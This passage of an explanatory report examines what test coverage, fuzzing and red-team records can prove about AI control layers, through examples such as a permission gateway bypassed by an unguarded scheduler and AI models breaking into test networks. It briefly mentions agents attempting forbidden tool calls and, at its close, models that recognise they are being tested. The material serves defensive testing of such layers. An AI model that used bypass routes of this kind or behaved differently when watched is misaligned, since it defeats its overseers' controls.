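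Researchers have had a similar dispute about mutation scores. In 2014, Just and colleagues found that suites that kill more mutants also detect more real faults, even when coverage is equal. In 2018, Papadakis and colleagues drew thousands of random suites for each of 231 real faults in Java programs. When they held suite size fixed, the correlation between mutants killed and detection of the real fault became weak or negligible, and they concluded that size explained most of the correlation.

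Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020) examined all four studies in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*. The group included an author from three of them. They argue that much of the apparent weakness comes from fixing the test set size and sampling at random, and they use one fault in a JavaScript compiler to show how.

The pool for this fault contains 6,068 tests, of which 23 detect it. A random suite containing a tenth of the pool misses any given one of the 23 with probability 0.9, so it misses all of them with probability about 0.9²³, or 9%. The other 91% of suites detect the fault, which leaves little difference between suites for the mutation score to predict.

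This puts a ceiling on the correlation. If a share *p* of the suites detect the fault and the mutation scores follow a bell curve, the highest possible correlation is

> *r*ₘₐₓ = exp(−*z*²/2) / √(2π*p*(1 − *p*)),

where *z* is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability *p*. At *p* = 50% the ceiling is about 0.8, and at 91% it is 0.56. For 15% of the 231 faults, it is below 0.1 when the suites contain a tenth of the tests. A researcher who reads 0.1 on the usual scale from 0 to 1 would call the link negligible, even if it were as strong as it could possibly be.

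Chen and colleagues show that fixing the size can strengthen the correlation, which should not happen if size were the true explanation. For a fault that only one test in the pool detects, the correlation was 0.39 when size varied and between 0.57 and 0.70 when it was fixed.

They also object to treating size as a separate cause. Developers write tests to run untested code or to expose a fault, not to reach a certain number, and the suite grows as a result. Holding size constant therefore removes part of the effect under study. This objection also applies to Inozemtseva and Holmes. The ceiling applies less directly, because they measured the share of mutants killed, not whether a suite detected one particular fault.

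Chen and colleagues then ran a fairer comparison on the same 231 faults. They built one kind of test suite by going through the developers' tests in random order and keeping a test only if it ran new code. They built a second kind by keeping a test only if it killed a new mutant. They compared each suite with the same number of tests chosen at random, and repeated this 100 times for each fault.

Both methods beat random choice. Choosing tests by coverage did at least as well as choosing by mutants until the suites covered all the code that the developers' tests could reach. After that, coverage could no longer guide the choice, but mutants still could. The best approach at every suite size was to choose by coverage first and then switch to mutants.

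They also removed tests from complete suites. Suites that kept only enough tests to preserve coverage lost much of their ability to detect the faults. Most suites that kept enough tests to kill the same mutants still detected the faults. A developer who deletes a gateway's tests as redundant because coverage stays at 100% may therefore be deleting the only test that catches a fault.

This work refutes the strong form of the original criticism, that coverage is merely a stand-in for the number of tests, but the practical advice still holds. High coverage is weak evidence of a strong suite, and tests that check very little can meet a 90% target. Low coverage is a reliable warning, since a test can't expose a fault in code it never runs.

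Apple's 2014 "goto fail" bug is a good example of a testing gap that a coverage report could have revealed. A duplicated line in Apple's code for secure connections made the program skip the step that verifies the server's signature, and then report success. The verification step was still in the code, but no test could have reached it, so a coverage report would have marked it as never executed. Van Deursen's *Learning from Apple's #gotofail Security Bug* recommends using coverage this way, as an indicator of missing tests.

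Developers had already found and fixed all 231 faults in Chen and colleagues' experiment, so the pool contained at least one test that detects each fault. The experiment therefore shows which method selects a useful test sooner when somebody has written one, but it can't show how well either method would lead a developer to a bypass that nobody has thought of testing.

### Missing code has no lines to cover

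A coverage tool calculates its percentage from the lines or branches in the program, so a check the programmer left out doesn't lower the percentage.

The Google Testing Blog's *Understanding Your Coverage Data* (2008) gives an example of a bug that tests can miss despite 100% coverage. A function can return success, a fatal error or a recoverable error, but the code that calls it handles only the fatal error and treats everything else as success. Two tests, one for success and one for the fatal error, reach 100% coverage. A third test, for the recoverable error, would expose the bug, but it looks redundant because it runs no new code.

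Tests of a control layer can easily cover every line and still miss a fault. Suppose a policy engine can answer "allow", "deny" or "ask the user", and a tool refuses the call on "deny" and otherwise continues. Tests of "allow" and "deny" cover every line of the tool, but they don't reveal that on "ask the user" it runs the call without waiting for the user.

Programmers call these faults of omission. Several studies have counted them, with different definitions and very different samples:

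| Source | Sample | Share involving missing code |
|---|---|---|
| Duraes and colleagues | 668 faults found after release in 12 open-source programs | 64% |
| Robert Glass's estimate | Software defects in general | about 35% from missing logic paths |
| *Spectrum-based Software Fault Localization* | Real faults in the Java database that Chen and colleagues used | 30% |

The first study, *Field Studies on Resilience* by Duraes, Fonseca and colleagues, is the most relevant to passing test suites because every fault in its sample had escaped whatever testing took place before release. The study classified faults by the change that repaired them. The most common type was a missing `if` with the statements it controls. Another 8% were a missing "and" condition, like the forgotten approval in the example above. Of the 167 faults in checking data and conditions, 113 were missing checks or conditions,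 53 were wrong ones and one was superfluous.

These figures come from old programs written mostly in C, and more than a third of the faults are from one text editor. "Missing code" also includes small slips such as a variable without a starting value. Cook quotes the estimate by Glass, a software engineer, in a blog post. A reader who had surveyed many such classifications replied there that the share depends heavily on context. The 30% comes from *Spectrum-based Software Fault Localization* (2016), a survey of methods for finding the faulty line in a program. Omissions are common, but nobody seems to have measured their share in AI control layers.

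Omissions are also hard for automatic tools to repair. In *GLAD*, Kang and Yoo (2022) looked at 48 Java faults that no automatic repair tool had fixed, although each repair needed only 16 to 63 added characters. Omissions played a part in 39 of them. Most repair tools work by changing a faulty line, and an omission may not have one. This was a sample of difficult cases, so the proportion doesn't apply to faults in general.

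Omissions are a recognised class of vulnerability in access control. "Missing Authorization" ranks fourth in the *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), up from ninth a year earlier. The non-profit organisation MITRE compiles this annual list from public vulnerability records. The ranking combines how common and how severe each weakness is, so it doesn't show how often the weakness occurs. MITRE lists no case of missing authorization in the catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited.

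Tests written to increase coverage can still detect some omissions. Since nearly a third of the faults in Chen and colleagues' database involve omitted code, some of the faults that their coverage-based suites detected were probably omissions. A test written to run one line can reveal that a nearby line is missing. This works when the missing check belongs in code that the tests already run with suitable inputs, but it works less well for what Marick (2000), in *Faults of Omission*, calls omissions in design and in requirements. The unguarded scheduler is an omission in design, because nobody decided that scheduled commands should pass through the gateway.

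Cook points out that a programmer who did not think of a case is unlikely to write a test for it, and suggests that someone else should write the tests. Some readers reply that writing the tests first also helps, because the programmer then thinks about what could go wrong before any code exists.

### Counting routes and restrictions instead of lines

The computer scientist John Regehr defines a coverage metric as a function that maps each run of a program to a set of targets. Under this definition, the targets could be routes to the disk, permissions, or prohibitions, as well as lines of code.

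*Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) reports statement and branch coverage for an agent that answers drivers' questions about their cars. Measuring coverage is a sensible way to find parts of the agent's code that no test runs. But one general function often handles every tool call, so tests that call only a few tools can run every line of that function and leave most of the permissions untested.

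*Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria* (Kahani and Bagherzadeh, 2026) takes its coverage targets from the workflow's specification. The targets are each agent that a request can reach, each tool an agent may use, each tool an agent must not use, and each handoff between agents. The customer-service system in the paper's mutation study has 3 agents, 2 permissions, 4 prohibitions and 4 handoffs, so a complete suite must cover 13 targets.

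They count a prohibition as tested only if the record contains explicit evidence, such as an attempted call or a refusal. A test in which the agent doesn't call the forbidden tool is not enough. Under this rule, the example gateway's developer could not count a quiet day with no forbidden writes as a test.

For each target in ten workflows, a language model wrote a user request that might lead the agents to that target. It had up to five attempts per target and received feedback after each. Mock tools replaced the real ones, recorded every call and rejected the forbidden ones.

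| Target | Number in the ten workflows | Reached by a test |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted tool | 65 | 45 (69%) |
| Handoff between agents | 41 | 31 (76%) |
| Forbidden tool | 248 | 23 (9%) |

Kahani and Bagherzadeh count the 23 cases in the last row as violations because an agent tried to call a tool it was not supposed to use. For example, when asked for recent viral posts, a social media agent tried to run a web search, which was outside its permissions. The number of violations is useful information about the agents, and a low number is a good sign.

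The same number is a problem for anyone testing the gate, because the agent attempted the targeted call in only 23 of the 248 cases. In the other 225, the gate had nothing to refuse, so testing it would require a scripted call. Kahani and Bagherzadeh ran each evaluation once, again with GPT-4.1 mini, so a second run could give different counts.

The method measures only the targets it draws from the specification, so it misses any tool, or any pair of an agent and a tool, that the specification leaves out. In these ten workflows, the 65 permissions and 248 prohibitions cover every possible pair of an agent and a tool, so there were no gaps among the tools that the specifications name. A workflow that forbids nothing also gets 100% for testing its prohibitions, even though there are none to test.

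The example gateway shows how much the choice of list matters. These are the results for the same six tests:

| What the developer counts | Covered by the six tests |
|---|---|
| Lines of the gateway | 8 of 8 |
| Branches of the gateway | 4 of 4 |
| Tools that call the gateway | 2 of 2 |
| Tools that can write to the disk | 2 of 3 |

Only the last row reveals the scheduler. The third row is also a count of routes, but its list of routes comes from the gateway's callers, so it leaves out any tool that bypasses the gateway.

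Measuring code coverage for the whole system would also help, because it would show that the scheduler's lines never ran. But the developer could cover those lines with a test that schedules a harmless command that writes inside the workspace. Every line and route would then count as covered, even though no test had tried a forbidden write through the scheduler.

A better list of targets pairs each route with each outcome, so every route needs one write that should succeed and one that should fail. Three routes give six targets, and the developer's suite covers four of them. A test of a forbidden write through the scheduler would fail at once and expose the bypass. Repeating all six during start-up, recovery and shutdown brings the total to 24, which is still few enough to test. Each target stands for many possible inputs, so one test per target is not enough.

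Testers also need a list of the routes to test. *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) describes how to map an agent's workflows without access to its code and write a test for each point where the agent could break a rule. To judge how complete the map is, the researchers compare it with an inventory of functions compiled from the agent's policy documents. This comparison can reveal a documented function that the map lacks, but not a function missing from both the map and the inventory.

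For file writes, the developer has a more independent source in the operating system, which can record which programs change files during a week of ordinary use. The developer can compare that record with the gateway's log. If the scheduler ran a job that week, its writes would appear in the operating system's record but not in the log.

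## What does a fuzzing campaign that finds nothing show?

A fuzzing campaign that finds nothing shows that one fuzzer, in some number of tries, possibly billions, triggered no failure that its oracle could recognise. Readers can conclude little about a control layer from this until the developer also explains which inputs the fuzzer could produce and what the oracle would have counted as a failure.

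### How a coverage-guided fuzzer works

Many fuzzers use code coverage to decide what to try next. The developer supplies a program and a few valid inputs, called seeds, and the fuzzer repeats these steps, often more than a thousand times a second:

1. Pick an input from the collection, which at first contains only the seeds.
2. Alter it at random, for example by changing a character or deleting a section.
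3. Run the program on the altered input and record which code runs.
4. If the input reached new code, add it to the collection.
5. If the program failed, save the input and report it.

The fourth step lets the fuzzer build on what it has found. Suppose the seed is a call that writes `/work/notes.txt` through the example gateway. Most alterations produce another file name inside the workspace and run the same lines of code. Eventually one changes the folder, say to `/wqrk/notes.txt`, and the gateway's refusal code runs for the first time. The fuzzer keeps that input and alters it too, although it has no information about paths or permissions.

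The developer also has to write a harness, a short program that turns each generated input into a call to the software under test. A harness that calls only the file tool will never test the scheduler.

### Most fuzzers notice only crashes

By default, fuzzers usually treat a crash or a hang as a failure and everything else as success. Developers often add a memory-error detector such as AddressSanitizer, which stops the program as soon as it touches memory it shouldn't. This works well for programs that decode images or read network messages, where memory errors are a common danger.

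Fuzzing that detects only crashes works badly for a permission gate. If the gateway wrongly returns `ALLOW` for `/etc/hosts`, nothing crashes, so the fuzzer reports nothing. A fuzzer that calls the gateway through the wrapper will miss crashes too, because the wrapper turns them into refusals.

Görz, Mathis and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Assessment of Fuzzers using Mutation Analysis*, measured how much fuzzers miss by running four of them on 141,278 mutants of six open-source programs, one of which they fuzzed through two entry points. Evaluating each fuzzer took about four years of processor time, even after they combined mutants that could not interfere with one another.

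| Fuzzer | Mutants reached | Mutants caught | Caught with a memory-error detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFL++ | 30.9% | 8.8% | 9.1% |
| Honggfuzz | 30.4% | 8.7% | 9.0% |
| AFL | 24.6% | 8.4% | 8.5% |
| libFuzzer | 25.9% | 7.5% | 7.9% |

AFL++, the best of the four fuzzers, caught 28.3% of the mutants it reached without the detector and 34.2% of those it reached with it. The share of all mutants that it caught rose only from 8.8% to 9.1%, because it reached about 27% of them with the detector instead of 31%. This drop probably occurred because the detector slows the program down.

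These percentages are useful for comparing fuzzers, but they don't estimate the share of real faults that a fuzzer finds. Görz and colleagues point out that no fuzzer could score 100%, because some mutants are equivalent to the original program and others change code that is extremely hard to trigger. The number of mutants a fuzzer reaches also depends heavily on the entry point. They fuzzed one program, a library for looking up internet addresses with 4,822 mutants, through two different functions. No fuzzer reached more than 88 mutants through the function that creates queries, while AFL++ reached 941 through the function that reads replies.

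But equivalent mutants explain little of the low score. Görz and colleagues examined 100 mutants that had survived a further 24 hours of fuzzing. They judged that 11 were equivalent and 5 might cause a crash. The other 84 changed the program's behavior in ways that a crash oracle was unlikely to detect, so more fuzzing would probably not have helped catch them.

Running more fuzzers would not help much either. AFL++ alone caught 94.9% of the mutants that any of the four fuzzers caught, and adding Honggfuzz, the most useful second fuzzer, caught another 3.2%. A developer who reports clean runs from four fuzzers with the same harness and oracle has little more evidence than one who reports a clean run from the best of them.

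### Oracles that recognise a wrong "allow"

A marker file is one of the simplest oracles for a control layer. The tester puts a file with known contents outside the workspace, runs each generated call in a disposable container, and checks the file. If the contents have changed, the harness triggers a crash so that an ordinary fuzzer records a failure.

A marker file can reveal a path that bypasses the gateway, which a check of the gateway's answer can't. If the harness also sends calls to the scheduler and waits long enough for the scheduled command to run, the marker changes even though the gateway never ran. But a marker reveals only writes to itself. If the marker is `/etc/marker`, a faulty gateway could allow writes to `/work-backup/keys` without the tester finding out. Recording every write outside the workspace catches more of these writes. Both methods are slower than calling the gateway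 directly, so the fuzzer tests fewer inputs in the same time.

Deleting the gateway's path check and rerunning the fuzzer is a quick test of the oracle. If the fuzzer still reports nothing after an hour, its failure to find bugs in the real gateway is very weak evidence that the gateway works.

An oracle can also compare the software with a second, simpler version of itself. Amazon does this for Cedar, a language for writing access policies. To check whether a user may do something, an application sends a request to Cedar's engine, which allows the request if at least one policy permits it and none forbids it. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team wrote the engine in the programming language Rust and a much shorter reference model in Lean, a language for writing both programs and proofs. The part that decides requests takes 4,877 lines of Rust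 and 897 lines of Lean.

A fuzzer generates policies, data and requests and sends them to both versions. Any difference between the answers counts as a failure, even if nothing crashed. The team fuzzes each test target for six hours a day, which means millions of inputs for most targets. Some code, such as the code that reads policies, has no model to compare against, so the fuzzer checks a general property instead. For example, printing a policy as text and reading it back in should produce the original policy.

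These tests found 21 bugs, 10 by comparing the engine with the model and 11 by checking properties. In one case, the engine accepted IP addresses containing numbers in base eight, and the model did not. Such numbers are risky in an access rule because one program may read `010` as eight and another as ten. A disagreement doesn't show which version is wrong, and in at least one case the model was wrong because it rejected a valid address.

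Most of the work went into generating the inputs. If the fuzzer generated policies and requests independently, most policies would refer to things that did not exist, and the campaign would mainly test error messages. The team therefore generates a description of the data first, then data, policies and requests that fit it. Even then, 35.5% of the conditions from one generator were just "true" or "false". A new generator reduced that share to 9.7%.

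Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine bugs that the fuzzing missed, a record that few developers publish. The nine fall into equal groups:

- **The fuzzer never produced the right input (3).** One of these bugs was in the engine's `in` operation, which policies use to ask whether a user belongs to a group.
- **The generators produced only well-formed policies or data descriptions (3),** so they could not expose mistakes in handling malformed ones.
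- **No test called the affected function (3).**

The bug in `in` is the most worrying for access control because a wrong result for group membership can produce a wrong access decision. It survived even though the oracle would have detected it. The last group resembles the unguarded scheduler, except that it lies inside Cedar itself. These tests also cannot reveal an application that deletes a file without calling the engine.

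Comparison also misses any mistake that the model and the engine share, for example because their authors misunderstood a rule in the same way.

### Estimating what the fuzzer has not seen

The Cedar team says it chose six hours for no particular reason, although coverage has usually levelled off or is growing slowly by then. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) offers a more principled way to decide when to stop, borrowed from ecology. An ecologist who samples insects in a rainforest won't catch every species, but can estimate how likely the next insect is to belong to a new species. Böhme treats each generated input as an insect. Its species is what the program does with it, such as the path it takes through the code and whether it crashes.

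Let *n* be the number of inputs so far, and let *f*₁ be the number of behaviours that have occurred exactly once. Then

> chance that the next input shows a new behaviour ≈ *f*₁ / *n*.

The formula comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who credited it to Alan Turing. If the *n* inputs are put in random order, the last one shows a new behaviour only when no other input shows the same behaviour. There are *f*₁ such inputs, so the chance that one of them comes last is *f*₁/*n*. The next input the fuzzer generates is in almost the same position, so its chance of showing a new behaviour is about *f*₁/*n*.

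Suppose a fuzzer has run the gateway ten million times without a failure, and 40 behaviours occurred exactly once. The chance that the next input shows something new is about 40 in 10 million, or 4 in a million. The expected wait for a new behaviour is therefore about 250,000 inputs, or around four minutes at 1,000 inputs a second. Any failure would also be a new behaviour, so the estimated chance that the next input causes one is at most 4 in a million.

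For the failure rate alone, the rule of three gives a tighter upper bound from the same clean run, about 0.3 in a million. Böhme's estimate is still useful because it measures how much the fuzzer has yet to explore, which a count of passes can't show.

Böhme notes that the estimate covers only inputs that this fuzzer can generate by altering these seeds. It also covers only failures that the oracle can detect. In the earlier mutant without the `"/"`, a write to `/work-backup/keys` runs the same lines as a write to `/work/notes.txt`, so a fuzzer that records only new paths and crashes treats the two calls as the same behaviour. The estimate could therefore fall almost to zero while the gateway allowed writes to the neighbouring folder.

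Böhme writes that testing can show that "bugs are absent with a certain likelihood", namely one minus the estimate, which is 99.9996% in the example. This is the estimated share of the fuzzer's inputs that would show nothing new, but it could be misread as the probability that the gateway has no bugs.

### Each discovery costs more than the last

Böhme ran the fuzzer AFL for a week on libjpeg-turbo, an image-reading library that many browsers use. The table shows the campaign after 12 and 24 hours.

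| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths found | 4,944 | about 5,100 |
| Paths seen exactly once | 447 | 95 |
| Chance that the next input finds a new path | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |
| Expected wait for a new path | 1.5 minutes | 15 minutes |

In its second 12 hours, the fuzzer found only about 150 new paths, and by the end of that period each new path took ten times as long to find. After a week and 973 million inputs, it had found 5,392 paths and no crashes.

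The time since the last discovery is a poor guide to this slowdown. After 12 hours, AFL's display showed no discoveries for almost 18 minutes. After 24 hours, it showed one from 31 seconds earlier, so a tester who relied on the display would have stopped at the wrong time.

Böhme also estimates the total number of paths that the fuzzer could ever find. If *S* is the number found so far and *f*₂ is the number seen exactly twice, the total is roughly

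> *S* + *f*₁² / (2*f*₂).

With 70 paths seen twice after 12 hours and 42 after 24, this gives estimated totals of about 6,400 and 5,200 paths. The fuzzer eventually found 5,392, so the 24-hour estimate, which implied that the campaign was about 98% complete, was too low. The error is small, but an underestimate would encourage a tester to stop early.

*Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues, 2025) explains why such estimates are hard to check. Nobody knows how much code is reachable in a large program, so researchers have relied on small programs, which may not be representative. The paper proposes two ways to check the estimates. One is to generate large artificial programs whose reachable code is known in advance. The other is to divide the records of a real campaign into 15-minute blocks, then into 60-minute blocks,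 and compare the resulting estimates. The block length is arbitrary, so testers shouldn't trust an estimate that changes much with it.

### Estimates that are too low or too high

The species formula assumes that every input comes from the same unchanging source. A coverage-guided fuzzer breaks this assumption because each discovery changes the collection it generates later inputs from. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, call the effect adaptive bias. As the fuzzer learns, its chance of finding a particular error goes up. They found that the standard estimators then substantially underestimate the risk, and that an engineer who relied on them might need a campaign orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended level of safety. They also propose estimators that allow for adaptive bias.

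The estimate can also be too high if the tester counts lines or blocks of code instead of whole paths. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives the example of a program whose first input runs 23 blocks of code. Each block has been run by exactly one input, so the formula gives a probability of 23, although a probability cannot exceed 1. The hundredth input then enters a rarely used part of the program and runs about a thousand new blocks, which raises the estimate from 0.04 to more than 10.

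Lee and Böhme therefore count inputs instead of blocks. They take the number of inputs that ran at least one block that no other input ran, and divide it by *n*. In the example, this gives 3 in 100, or 0.03, after the hundredth input. If the 40 single occurrences in the gateway campaign were blocks of code all run by the same unusual input, the estimate would fall from 4 in a million to 1 in 10 million.

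On eight real programs, the new estimator's typical error was one-fifth of the old one's. A tester who waited for the old estimate to fall below a chosen threshold would have wasted about seven times as much time as one who used the new estimate. The old estimate tended to be too high on these programs, so the new method mainly saves effort. For adaptive fuzzers, the new estimator's error was as little as one-tenth of the old one's.

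Even when the source of inputs doesn't change, the estimate is at or above the true probability only on average. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, simulated a program with 20 equally common defects. After 50 reports, the estimated chance of meeting an unseen defect averaged 8.1%, and the true chance averaged 7.7%. But the estimate was at least as high as the true chance in only 57% of simulations. A developer therefore can't quote the figure from a single campaign as a 95% confidence bound.

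They mainly propose applying the formula to users instead of fuzzers. They argue that how often a fuzzer triggers a bug depends on the fuzzer's own randomness and doesn't show how people use the software. The same idea could be useful for a control layer. Suppose a developer logs 200,000 requests from agents at work, and 600 kinds of request occur exactly once. If agents keep working in the same way, about 0.3% of future requests will be of a kind that isn't in the log. That is a better guide to everyday use than an estimate from fuzzing, though it doesn't cover an agent that is trying to get around the controls.

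Some failures are a matter of degree. A program that checks a password may take slightly longer when more of the guess is right, and an attacker can use the difference to work out the password. In *Risk Estimation in Differential Fuzzing via Extreme Value Theory*, Baez, Frias and colleagues (2025) look for such leaks by running a program on pairs of secrets and measuring the largest difference in the work it does. They then use the statistics of rare extremes to forecast how much larger the difference would get with more fuzzing. Their results are mixed. In one example, the method forecast a largest difference of about 43 instructions over the next 1,000 inputs, with an upper limit of about 50, but the fuzzer found a difference of 84. Over 20,000 inputs, the largest difference was 96, just inside the forecast range.

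### The case against drawing conclusions

Spring (2023) argues in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* that if a fuzzer runs for 300 hours and finds no vulnerabilities, it is unclear what anyone should believe about how many remain. Spring also argues that the number can't be estimated the way ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake, by catching two samples and counting the fish that appear in both. It is often hard to tell whether two crashes have the same cause, and the method requires independent samples, which a program's outputs are not.

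Böhme's approach avoids the first problem by counting paths, which a tool can tell apart automatically, but it doesn't fully avoid the second, as adaptive bias shows. Böhme and Spring disagree less than they appear to, because Böhme estimates how likely the next input is to reveal something new, while Spring asks how many vulnerabilities are left. A chance of one in a million per input could come from a single flaw that one input in a million triggers, or from a thousand flaws that each need one input in a billion. An attacker needs only one flaw, so the developer of a control layer needs to know how many are left, which the species estimate doesn't show.

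Spring also uses the theory of computation to argue that no general method can list every vulnerability in every program. This limit does not rule out exhaustive tests of one small component, such as the permission table with 144 combinations.

### What fuzzers had missed by 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic described vulnerabilities that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found in widely used software. One was in FFmpeg, a library that many programs use to play and convert video. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, call FFmpeg one of the most thoroughly tested software projects in the world, and much of that testing was fuzzing. The flaw had been there for 16 years. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without catching it.

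FFmpeg divides each video frame into numbered slices and reserves one value to mean that a given spot belongs to no slice. A normal frame has only a handful of slices. If a frame has more than 65,000, one slice gets the reserved value as its number, and the program writes outside its memory.

Fuzzers ran the faulty line, and a memory-error detector would have detected the failure, but they never generated the one unusual frame that triggers it. Coverage feedback gave them little help, because a frame with 300 slices runs much the same code as a frame with 200. A fuzzer that selects inputs for reaching new code is therefore unlikely to keep either frame and build on it.

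Five million runs is not a large number for a fuzzer, since AFL generated almost 200 times as many inputs for libjpeg-turbo in a week. But many more runs of the same kind might well have still missed the flaw. By the rule of three, five million clean runs suggest that fewer than one in a million such inputs would fail. That was very probably true, but it did not protect against somebody who had read the code and could build the right frame.

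The model read the source code, formed a hypothesis about what might go wrong, and ran the program to check. Carlini and colleagues confirmed the memory errors it found with AddressSanitizer, the same detector that fuzzers use, so its advantage over fuzzing came from the choice of inputs, not from a better oracle. For most of the surviving mutants that Görz and colleagues examined, the oracle was the obstacle. A developer who wants to learn something from a clean campaign has to address both the inputs and the oracle.

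FFmpeg is a single case that Anthropic chose to publicise, and Anthropic did not consider the flaw critical, so its broader test is more informative. Carlini and colleagues ran the model once on each of about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand projects from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for fuzzing open-source software. According to Böhme, that service was already generating some 10 trillion inputs a day by 2018. The model produced 595 crashes at the two mildest of five severity levels, and took full control of the program in ten cases. Some of the crashes may share a cause, and many are probably harmless. Even so, the model found a lot that years of large-scale fuzzing had missed.

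Another flaw was in a virtual machine monitor, the software that keeps virtual machines apart on a shared computer, which developers can use to sandbox AI agents. This monitor was written in a memory-safe language, which normally rules out the kind of error that AddressSanitizer looks for. But such languages let programmers suspend the protection for particular operations, and a monitor has to do so because it deals directly with the hardware. The flaw was in one of those operations, and it lets a hostile program inside the virtual machine write to the host's memory, although the model failed to turn this into a working attack.

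Anthropic did not name the monitor because its developers had not yet fixed the flaw. Carlini and colleagues do not say whether anyone had fuzzed it, so the case is weaker evidence about fuzzing than FFmpeg is. It does show that the claim "written in a memory-safe language" can have exceptions, as can "every call passes through the gateway". Cedar's developers avoid these exceptions in their engine by using only the safe part of Rust. A virtual machine monitor needs some unsafe operations, but its developers can list them and write a harness that reaches each one.

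## Does a clean result carry over to other attackers and to the deployed system?

A clean test result carries over only if the new situation resembles the test. Real cases in 2026 showed three ways it may not. The next attacker may be more capable than the tester, as Claude Mythos Preview was more capable than the fuzzers that missed the FFmpeg flaw. The deployed system may have connections or settings that the test system lacked. Someone may change the software after the test.

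### The same network against a stronger attacker

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, builds simulated company networks and measures whether a model can take control of them without human help. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives results for AISI's hardest network so far, Zero Energy. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never broke in, but two later OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, broke in on every run they completed.

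Anyone who saw only GPT-5.6 Sol's record could have concluded that the network was secure, and there were other reasons to think so. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI spent five months on the network and built it with a security company, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Earlier AISI networks contained a deliberate weakness for models to find, but this one had none. AISI's chief executive wrote that the institute had expected the network to hold for much longer.

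GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. A model with a success rate below 78% would succeed 12 times in a row less than one time in twenty, so with 95% confidence, Astra's success rate under these conditions is at least 78%.

The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI switched off the safeguards that normally restrict the models' use for hacking, and no security team was defending the network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that a setup error gave the model extra access. The result therefore doesn't show that a member of the public could use these models to break into a real company, but it does show that GPT-5.6 Sol's failures were a poor guide to what the next model would do. A company network is not an AI control layer, but a developer who tests a sandbox with this year's model and expects it to hold next year's is also assuming that one model's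 failures predict the next model's.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the same two model generations on a larger set of targets. Irregular tests AI models' hacking abilities, and its FrontierCyber challenges use real software and hardware.

| Difficulty of the challenge | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

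GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on easy, medium and hard challenges, so there was little indication in its results that the easy ones would prove much weaker against a better attacker. Both models failed every elite challenge, but a stronger model might succeed on those, as GPT-6 Astra did on Zero Energy.

### What a record of failed attacks should state

A report that no attack succeeded means little unless the developer also says who attacked and how hard they tried. The time limit alone can matter a lot. In AISI's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest success took 5 hours and 18 minutes, so if AISI had stopped every run after five hours, it would have recorded 12 failures out of 12. The formula for clean runs would then put the success rate below about 22% with 95% confidence. That bound would be correct for five-hour attacks, but the same model succeeds at least 78% of the time when it has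 longer.

GPT-6.2 Astra's successes took a median of about 15 hours and cost a median of $168. GPT-6 Astra was slower, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429. A one-day limit would have turned at least six of GPT-6 Astra's 11 successes into failures. An attacker can easily afford a two-day attempt, so a record of tests that stop after one day leaves out an obvious threat.

A count of failed attacks also doesn't show how close the attacker came, or whether it was still improving when the test ended. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an earlier AISI exercise, a simulated attack with 32 steps. AISI reported that it finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, so the seven failed attempts must have averaged about 18 steps, more than half of the attack. Performance was still improving when the runs reached their limit of 100 million tokens,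 the pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

Some attempts never test the control. Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, lists 473 attack cases against a gate outside the model, but states that 440 of them never reached it. Only the other 33 tested the gate's checks, and one of those exposed a flaw. That is 3% of the cases that tested the gate, but 0.2% of the full list. Neither figure estimates how often real attacks would succeed, because Leong chose the cases instead of sampling them from real attacks. But a developer who reported one success in 473 attacks would overstate the number of attacks that tested the gate by a factor of about 14.

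It also matters whether the attacker could learn from each refusal. A four-digit padlock has 10,000 combinations, so 40 blind guesses have a 0.4% chance of opening it. If the lock clicked whenever one digit was right, 40 guesses would always be enough. A fixed list of attacks is like the blind guesses, because the tester sends the same list however the gate responds. The models that broke into Zero Energy did adapt. According to AISI, they formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its networks before.

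A useful record for the example gateway might look like this, with invented figures:

| What to state | Entry |
|---|---|
| Attacker | An agent running a named model, with its safeguards off |
| Knowledge and access | Had read the gateway's code; started with an ordinary user's permissions |
| Attempts | 60 runs, of which 55 finished and 5 crashed |
| Effort | Up to 48 hours and $500 a run |
| Adaptation | Saw every refusal and could change its approach |
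| Calls that reached the gateway | 1,900, through the file tool and the shell tool |
| Result | No write outside the workspace, according to the operating system's record |

The five crashed runs belong in the record because the gateway did not stop those attacks. A careful reader can also see from the line about calls that no attempt used the scheduler.

### Models that recognise a test

Developers increasingly use AI agents as test attackers, or watch an agent at work to see whether it breaks the rules. In either case, the result may depend on whether the agent recognises that it is being tested.

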